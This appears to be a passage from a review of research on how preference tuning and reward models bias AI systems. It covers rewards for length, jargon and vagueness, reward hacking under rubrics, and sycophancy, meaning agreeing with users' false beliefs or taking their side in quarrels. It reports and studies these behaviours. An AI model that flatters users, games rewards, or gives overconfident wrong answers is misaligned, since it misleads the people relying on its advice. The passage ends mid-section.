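Both starting models had already gone through their developers' preference tuning, so the experiment shows the effect of a further round, not the first. Choosing from eight short phrases also leaves out most of what makes up tone in a real reply. The test covers only kindness and frankness, so it can't show whether preference tuning helps a model adjust its register, for example by using plainer words with a hurried amateur baker than with a professional.

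## Length, formatting and jargon mistaken for quality

An annotator may choose the page of seven reasons over the short question about the dough because the page contains the right answer, but the preference data include only the choice, not the reason for it. The page is also longer, has headings and uses words like "fermentation". A reward model can better predict the annotator's choice by giving credit for any of these features, and length is much easier to detect than a correct account of what cold does to yeast. This can happen even if a feature is only somewhat more common in chosen replies than in rejected ones.

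Length meets that condition. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite a study in which an AI annotator following a rule to favour longer replies matched 57.1% of the human votes on Arena. The lean is mild, but optimisation can exaggerate it. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's replies follow a bell curve, and the reward model adds *a* points for each standard deviation of extra length. If nothing else in the score depends on length, the ideal tuned model's average length rises by

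a / β standard deviations

If *a* is 0.1, a reply one standard deviation longer should win only 52.5% of comparisons. But if β is also 0.1, tuning lengthens the average reply by one standard deviation, making it longer than 84% of the model's replies before tuning.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that assistants learned to write longer replies during RLHF, and that the extra length could inflate benchmark scores. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the correlation between length and reward in their experiments ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 on three preference datasets.

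### Pairs that differ in one feature

A correlation between length and reward can't show that length itself earns the reward, since longer replies may also contain more useful information. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore built pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both.

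The researchers tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. A vague reply makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In their example of jargon, a sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of the 100 pairs for each feature. Paid annotators judged the pairs for four of the features, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of their field.

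The table compares the majority's choices with those of four open reward models. The last two columns show the effect, in percentage points, of a fix described below. "Disagreement" is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the majority differed.

| Added feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Change in models' rate after the fix | Change in disagreement after the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
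| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Sycophancy | Less often than people | About 50% | −7.9 | +3.8 |

The reward models chose the jargon version less than half the time, but people chose it far less often. Models and people disagreed on more than 50% of the jargon pairs. Two judges choosing independently at these rates would disagree on about 49%, so the models' scores did not usefully predict when people would accept jargon.

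Model and human preferences were closest on structure, differing on only about 13% of pairs. People did like the structured replies, at least for the one-sentence questions in this test. However, the paper's printed instruction for removing structure is a copy of the one for removing sycophancy. This may be only a printing error, but it leaves some doubt about what the annotators compared.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one reply was structured, annotators preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time, although people mostly rejected jargon in the controlled pairs. The most likely explanation is that technical terms often accompany real expertise, and annotators chose the expertise. A reward model trained on their choices can't easily separate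 jargon from expertise.

To correct this, they added training pairs in which the feature counted against a reply. They took existing pairs in which neither reply had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen one. Between 500 and 1,000 examples per feature were enough to change the models' choices substantially, with little effect on RewardBench scores. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

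The improvement came mainly from jargon and vagueness. The models' preference for length weakened, but the change in disagreement was well within the margin of error, as were the small increases in disagreement for structure and sycophancy. This pattern makes sense because the added pairs always treat the feature as a fault. That works for jargon, which people usually disliked, but it can teach a reward model to penalize a list that people would have wanted.

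### Strong reward models can overcorrect

Developers have since filtered their training data to reduce the preference for long replies, sometimes with the opposite result. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each school maths problem in a set, they obtained a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one. The padded solutions averaged 477 words and the originals 171. Since padding does not make a solution less correct, a reward model should rank both versions above the incorrect solution equally often.

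An older model based on DeBERTa favoured the padded solutions. It barely distinguished correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but chose the correct one much more often when that one was padded. Several newer models favoured concise solutions and sometimes scored a short wrong one above a long correct one. This is a different fault from preferring the shorter of two correct solutions, because the preference for brevity overrides correctness.

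Fein and colleagues corrected both faults without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations for padded solutions and for concise ones, took the difference as the direction that represents length, and removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. On more varied replies, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in the DeBERTa model. In one of the newer models it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31, which is an improvement if that model had been penalising length too much. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

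They also used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 replies. In comparisons that adjusted for length, the new selections beat the original ones slightly more than half the time for four of the five models, but only 46.2% of the time for the fifth. Average accuracy on maths problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, almost entirely because of the DeBERTa model.

They also report a bias toward particular language models' styles. They measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to a reply, compared with the median of the other nine. A reply to which Qwen assigns an unusually high probability, for example, resembles Qwen's writing more than that of the other models. They correlated this measure with the reward for 4,800 replies. The average strength of the correlation was about 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds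 to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the replies ranked.

Fein and colleagues conclude that style biases the rewards. That is plausible, but a correlation between style and reward could also arise if some models write better replies and the reward model correctly scores them higher. Showing that style itself matters would require comparing replies with the same content in different models' styles, much like the controlled pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. If the bias is real, it would be hard to correct because style is harder to separate from content than length is. Fein and colleagues doubt that removing a single direction would work.

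### When one bias replaces another

Correcting a reward model for length can also change features that nobody meant to change. Suppose longer replies tend to hedge more, so that length and confident wording have a correlation of −0.5 in the reference model's replies. Both follow bell curves, both earn 0.2 points per standard deviation, and β is 0.1. The two rewards then partly cancel, and tuning raises each feature by

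(0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.1 = 1 standard deviation

If the developer removes the reward for length, confidence rises by 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 standard deviations, and length falls to 1 standard deviation below where it started. The reward for confidence has not changed, but the reward for length no longer limits confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of effect reward bias substitution.

They looked for it by tuning Llama 3.2 3B with one of the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a reply and trained the model four times at each value of λ. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

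| Measure | Before tuning | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the heavier penalty, the model became more confident but got many more answers wrong. The multiple-choice test did not detect this problem, and a measure of sycophancy did not change significantly. Tuning without a penalty had not caused this harm, so Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to the penalty. They interpret it as pressure moving from length to confidence.

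The experiment supports the first part of that conclusion better than the second. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the change. Tuning without a penalty had lengthened replies by only 12 tokens, under a limit of 256, so there was little length bias to remove. The lighter penalty returned replies to roughly their original length, with no clear loss of accuracy given the margin of error. The serious harm appeared when the penalty pushed replies well below that length.

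The broader argument in *Reward Bias Substitution* doesn't depend on this experiment. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can always distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved, even if the true quality of every reply is known. In the worked example, the increase in confidence depended on the −0.5 correlation in the reference model's replies, so the same corrected reward could have a different effect with a different reference model. Developers therefore have to optimise against the corrected reward and examine the resulting replies, including features they did not try to correct. None of the 30 published works the researchers surveyed reported enough of this evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

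*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), by Huang, Qiu and colleagues, estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. In a retest on five reward models, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across replies to many different prompts. But among replies to the same prompt, which are what best-of-N compares, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For four of the five models, the corrected reward now favoured shorter replies. The effect on quality was small and varied by model. Replies selected using the corrected reward won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons with those selected using the original reward.

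### When people want the longer reply

One might object that the preference for length these methods correct is often not a fault. Someone planning a funeral abroad may need a long answer. When Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of replies that annotators disagreed about, the most common cause of disagreement was how much detail to give. If annotators choose a longer reply because it contains something they need, a reward model that ignores length loses useful information.

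The simplest remedy for length bias is to balance the training data so that length no longer predicts which reply annotators chose. Singhal and colleagues did this, and Lamparth and colleagues report that it lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6% on one dataset, where guessing would give 50%, and by 7 to 8 points on two others. These figures are hard to interpret on their own. If annotators sometimes chose long replies for bad reasons, a better reward model would match their choices less often and appear less accurate.

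In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) looked at prompts on which annotators favoured the longer reply. They tested length balancing and a method that trains separate scores for length and quality, then discards the length score. According to Lamparth and colleagues, both methods more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on these prompts. An assistant tuned with the balanced reward model averaged 125 tokens per reply, down from 198 before RLHF. GPT-4o preferred its replies in 25% of comparisons with an ordinarily tuned assistant, and the ordinary assistant's in 45%.

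Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the separate length score but learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. The resulting assistant wrote somewhat shorter replies than the ordinary one (228 tokens against 261). It won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%. This was a single training run with an AI judge, but the result suggests that much of the harm from length correction comes from applying the same correction to every prompt, whether or not the user needs a long answer.

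*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also adapts the correction, but to a whole dataset at a time. It edits only the reward model's final scoring layer. It first learns how to reduce the influence of seven features, including length, formatting and hedging. For each new set of replies, it then estimates which features affect the scores most and applies the corresponding edits, without using data on which replies people preferred.

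The researchers tested the method on 1,000 pairs of replies from Arena. In each pair, people had rejected a reply that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models matched people's choices on 32.8% of these pairs on average, and the worst matched on 20.3%. After editing, the average rose to 50.8%. The low average before editing is good evidence that reward models often choose wrongly when people want the plainer reply.

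The improvement is harder to judge because the test contains no pairs in which people wanted the longer reply. A reward model that chose at random would score 50%, but one that always chose the shorter reply would score 100%, so the test can't detect overcorrection. A matching set of pairs from the same votes, in which people wanted the longer reply, would show whether the edits had made the reward models better at predicting when people want the longer reply or only less likely to choose it.

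Tuning two small assistants with an edited reward model gave more reassuring results. Qwen3-4B's replies grew from 274 words to 331 under the original reward model, but only to 285 under the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated their quality at 4.24 out of 10 before tuning, 4.29 after tuning with the original reward model, and 4.53 with the edited one. In the judge's view, then, most of the extra length added almost nothing to quality. For Llama 3.2 3B, the edited reward model also produced shorter replies of about the same quality. Liu and colleagues had the judge check for sycophancy, which fell in both assistants, but not for overconfidence, the problem found in the earlier experiment.

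### Longer replies under rubrics

Replacing the preference-based reward with a rubric doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) that replies also lengthen under rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, while the rest penalised faults, such as false statements.

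During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains something" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its replies became longer and contained more incorrect claims. Judges without the rubric rated the trained model higher than the original on completeness, but lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these correlations don't establish that the balance of criteria caused the longer replies.

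The usual way of adding up a rubric makes such a cause plausible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the reward as the total weight of the criteria a reply meets, minus any penalties, divided by the total positive weight. Suppose a rubric for the dough message gives 5 points for identifying the cold kitchen and 1 point each for mentioning yeast, salt, flour, water, kneading and rising time. A short reply that identifies only the cold kitchen earns 5 out of 11, while a long one that mentions everything else but misses the cold kitchen earns 6. One alternative is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if a reply meets every criterion in it, so that easy points can't make up for missing an essential one in the same group.

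*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving the rubric unchanged but randomly varying which criteria count towards the reward, which makes it harder for a model to rely on any one of them. But if every criterion is equally likely to be dropped, most of the remaining weight will still, on average, be on criteria that reward a reply for including more.

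## How a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

Suppose the user with the flat dough had written, "it can't be the cold, yeast works at any temperature". A good reply would correct the mistake, while a sycophantic one would agree and blame the flour. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else, and it can harm people who rely on the advice. You can measure a reply's length from the reply alone, but to recognise sycophancy you also need to know what the user believes and whether it is true. This makes sycophancy harder to find in preference data and to remove from a reward model.

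### What annotators reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, were the first to closely analyze preference data for signs of sycophancy. They began by testing five assistants. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in that feedback.

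"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's views. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that an annotator would choose a reply, with the other features held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful replies.

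A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers generated thousands of replies that agreed with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare correction gave no explanation, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of detail. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

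Crowd-workers also usually preferred the correction with an explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from the difficulty of spotting a persuasive falsehood than from a wish to hear agreement.

Assistants sometimes repeat a user's mistake, for example by analysing a John Donne poem as the work of Sylvia Plath. Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model made this rarer under best-of-N sampling but more common during reinforcement learning. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

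Agreement is often the right response, though. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim was valid in HH-RLHF, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

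| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that annotators teach models to flatter. That is fair on average, but the Arena votes on invalid moral claims are a clear exception. Even a mild preference for agreement can have a large effect once a developer optimises for it.

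### How tuning amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy. They start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), and treat 1/β as the strength of optimisation.

Suppose a user holds a false belief, and 30% of the reference model's replies agree with it. Agreeing replies score 1 and corrections score 0. At strength 1, tuning multiplies the probability of each agreeing reply by e, or 2.72, and leaves the corrections at 1 before rescaling. The new agreeing share is

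0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.54

At strength 2 the multiplier is e², or 7.39, and the share rises to 76%. The scores are the same in both cases, so the extra agreement comes entirely from stronger optimisation.

The general result uses A, which is 1 for a reply that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that doesn't:

change in agreeing share = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

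Both quantities on the right are computed over the reference model's replies. The covariance is positive if agreeing replies have a higher average exp(r/β) than corrections. The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive.

For a yes-or-no feature like this one, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the agreeing share before tuning, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting replies. In the example at strength 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 = 0.36. Dividing by the overall average of 1.52 gives 0.24, which is the rise from 30% to 54%. Because p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1, tuning has little effect on a model that already agrees almost always or almost never. If only 2% of replies had agreed initially, the same scores would have raised the share to just 5%.

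When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the direction of change depends only on whether agreeing replies or corrections have the higher average score. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the very highest scores, which can reverse the direction. Suppose 5% of the corrections are excellent and score 3, while the rest still score 0. Agreeing replies still have the higher average, at 1 against 0.15. At strength 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37%, but at strength 2 it falls to 13% because the excellent corrections now get most of the weight. A few highly rated flattering replies could have the opposite effect.

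Best-of-N amplifies agreement in a similar way, but uses only the order of the scores. In the original example, it returns a correction only if all N replies are corrections, so agreement rises to 51% with two replies and 76% with four. The increase would be the same even if agreeing replies scored only 0.01 higher.

### From choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also ask which patterns in annotators' choices produce a positive reward gap. They consider pairs in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If annotators choose the agreeing reply with probability P, then under the Bradley-Terry formula its score minus the correction's score is log(P / (1 − P)), known as the log-odds. They average the log-odds over all such pairs to measure annotators' bias towards agreement. With unlimited data, and choices that fit the formula exactly, this average equals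 the mean reward gap.

This bias favours whatever the user believes, not one side of a debate. A developer could collect equal numbers of prompts from people on both sides of an issue and still train a reward model that gives higher scores to responses that agree with the user.

Annotators can choose agreement most of the time without producing a positive gap, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are so blatant that they lose 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. The mild replies score 0.41 above the corrections and the blatant ones 4.6 below, so the mean gap is

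0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 = −0.09

But this negative gap predicts less agreement only when optimisation is very weak. At strength 1, tuning on the same scores raises the share of agreeing replies from 30% to 37%, because it nearly eliminates the blatant ones and makes the mild ones more common.

Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, in which case the gap can have the opposite sign from the annotators' bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that a bias towards agreement still produces a positive gap if it is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on these pairs. For example, if every probability lies between 10% and 90% and the average error is 5 percentage points, the average log-odds must exceed 0.56, which corresponds to choosing agreement about 64% of the time. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more agreeable reply in 59% of the pairs where the two differed,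 and that figure includes agreement with true claims. Many real biases may therefore be too small for the guarantee to apply, although they could still produce a positive gap.

### A test on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma's test set. In some prompts the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure, and in others the user challenges the assistant's answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the replies.

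The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when the user suggested one. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

On the remaining prompts, corrections scored higher, so optimisation should reduce sycophancy there. Shapira and colleagues tested this by applying best-of-N selection to replies from a separate model. As N increased, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured it and fell on the others, as predicted. Preference tuning can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy depending on the prompts, which may help explain Sharma's mixed results. The test did not include human choices on these prompts, so it supports the link from reward to behaviour but not the one from annotators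 to reward.

The 30 to 40% figure is uncertain. The two instructions may have changed the tone and length of the replies as well as whether they agreed, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. One of the reward models is based on DeBERTa, like the one that Fein and colleagues found to favour padded solutions. Some prompts also do not clearly contain a false belief, so favouring agreement with them is not a fault. In one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer, and one example asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

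### When sycophancy appears in training

Most of the sycophancy in three small open models was present before preference tuning, which suggests that annotators' preferences were not the main cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured how often SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 gave up a correct answer, sided with the user's stated opinion, or were too accommodating when giving advice. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In every case, the score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of the score after preference tuning.

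This is good evidence that sycophancy can start before preference tuning, but it doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already been preference-tuned, so the smaller models may have learned sycophancy by imitating them.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that OLMo 3 7B gave up correct answers under pushback 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. This is a much larger increase than the same model showed on Yang's pushback test, where the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Yang's test used a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with citations, which usually succeeded even before DPO.

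Shapira's account of annotator bias does not explain the increase that Blank and colleagues found. They used Claude Sonnet 5 to check the DPO data for agreement with the user, and it flagged 5.9% of chosen replies and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was chosen just 10.6% of the time.

The source of the replies explains the increase better. The large Qwen model that wrote the chosen replies in about half of the pairs gave up correct answers 22.5 times as often as the tiny one that wrote the rejected replies. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. DPO had apparently passed on a difference between the two models that is not visible in individual pairs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also describes a largely unsuccessful attempt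 to find a signal of sycophancy in this data.

Tülu 3 fits the same explanation. Its DPO data came from a wider pool of models, with GPT judging the replies, and its sycophancy fell slightly at the DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced those replies with replies from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. The covariance result can still describe what happened, because DPO also implies a reward, but here the reward's bias did not come from people who preferred agreement.

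Some of the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from arises because different behaviours are treated as one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints of open models on multiple-choice questions in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every raw model already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and leaned further if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objected without giving a reason was largely absent from raw models but present in every model with later training.

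The first of these behaviours may have little to do with pleasing the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when the user and an outside source back different wrong answers, models defer to the outside source more often than to the user. Models would do this if they gave too much weight to any claim in the prompt, but not if they tended to flatter the user.

### Penalising agreement

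Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the original example at strength 1, the penalty equals 1, which cancels the advantage of the agreeing replies and keeps their share at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the model closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tuned model, among all models that agree no more often than the reference model. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty that stops agreement from rising on average.

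The method prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove what is already there. If most of it is present after supervised fine-tuning, as Yang and colleagues found, the penalty would not remove most of it.

Penalizing agreement with users who are wrong also requires a detector that can identify it. Agreement is often implicit, as when a reply includes only the evidence on the user's side. An assistant in training could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. If the detector classifies true beliefs as false, the penalty will discourage the assistant from agreeing with users who are right.

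Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tested a related penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic replies from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. They then measured how much warmer an assistant's feedback on 300 poems was when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. As N rose to 32, best-of-N sampling widened this difference under the original reward and narrowed it under the corrected one.

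That experiment shows that a penalty can reduce one kind of sycophancy when it is used to choose among finished replies. The experiment didn't involve training an assistant on the corrected reward or measuring whether the feedback became worse in other ways. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their own penalty in training either. They prove a limit on how much the model changes overall, but this doesn't guarantee that every other feature stays the same. Their penalty makes corrections more common as a group, without changing the relative probabilities within either the corrections or the agreeing replies. If corrections tend to be colder or longer, the assistant's replies will become colder or longer on average. Lamparth and colleagues warned about this kind of side effect with length penalties.

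### Who supplies the judgements

Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should matter more when people label replies to their own prompts, since they are judging their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that assistants become more sycophantic when the people who wrote the prompts label the replies than when someone else does. If they are right, developers who train on users' own votes have more reason to worry about sycophancy, which led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in April 2025.

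Nobody has tested this conjecture directly, and the indirect evidence from the comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is mixed. Arena visitors vote on replies to their own prompts, and they favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than the annotators of the other two datasets did. Across all claims, however, the preference for agreement was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF, where paid crowd-workers played the user. The datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and replies. In a direct test, the person who wrote each prompt and an independent annotator would judge the same pair of replies.

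Shapira and colleagues think their results support using feedback from written rules or AI models, which might avoid annotators' biases. But AI judges can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded replies for avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong.

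They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with these rubrics, and with others that prioritised the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases with the first rubrics, 36.9% with the opposite ones and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

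## Replies that people like but that serve them badly

The user who insists that the cold can't be the problem may enjoy a reply that agrees and rate it highly, but still have no bread at seven. Most research on the later effects of such replies concerns quarrels with friends, relatives and partners. An assistant can easily please a user in a quarrel by taking their side, and the other person doesn't get to rate the reply.

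### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared advice from 11 assistant models with advice from people. GPT-4o classified each reply as openly endorsing what the user had done or planned, openly objecting to it, or taking no clear stance. The main measure is the share of endorsements among replies that took a clear stance.

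The first test used 3,027 general requests for personal advice, with human replies from newspaper columnists and top-voted Reddit comments. The second used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers kept only posts where the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human rate of endorsement was zero by design. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In the third test, the models endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

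In their article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues summarize their results by saying that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported this as "49 percent more likely". The counts in the article's 2025 preprint show a larger relative difference. On the general requests, people endorsed the user's action in 39% of clear replies, while the models averaged 87%, ranging from 77% to 94%. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, a difference of 48 percentage points. A literal 49% increase would have put the models at 58%. The 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47 from the three tests, although the third had no human comparison.

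The same counts show that most of the models' replies took no clear stance. The models openly endorsed the user in about 25% of replies to the general requests and openly objected in only 3%, while people endorsed the user in 12% and objected in 19%. These shares are rougher than the headline figure because human checkers often disagreed about whether a reply was neutral or implicitly supportive. They still suggest that how rarely the models object matters at least as much as how often they endorse the user. Top-voted Reddit comments may also be blunter than what a friend would say.

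### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man spends Christmas at his brother's house and tells his parents there that his wife is six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Some participants read a reply telling the man that he had done nothing wrong, and others read one telling him that he had. In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

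The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after an agreeing reply than after a critical one. Willingness to repair combines apologising, doing something to improve matters and changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
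| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and half of those who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault in it, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one. Yet people rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the agreeing model more and were more willing to use it again for similar questions, by 0.61 points on the seven-point scale.

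The tone of an agreeing reply made no clear difference to how much it swayed people's judgement. People trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but an agreeing reply labelled as AI swayed them about as much. Telling users that the adviser is an AI would therefore probably do little to protect them.

The experiments have no neutral condition, which makes it hard to say how much of the difference comes from the agreement. Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical version of GPT-4o to regard the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They explain that they left out neutral replies because people often took them as agreement. That is a fair reason, but it means the results compare a supportive model with a critical one. In the imagined disputes, the critical model's position matched the forum's verdict. For the live chat, however,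 the researchers chose deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so the critical model may have persuaded some participants to apologise when they may have done nothing wrong.

### Enjoyment and effort

Hall and Hart (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior*, compared three chatbots. According to Lee's (2026) Korean-language account, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of the three. One chatbot affirmed their view, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour, a condition that resembles everyday use.

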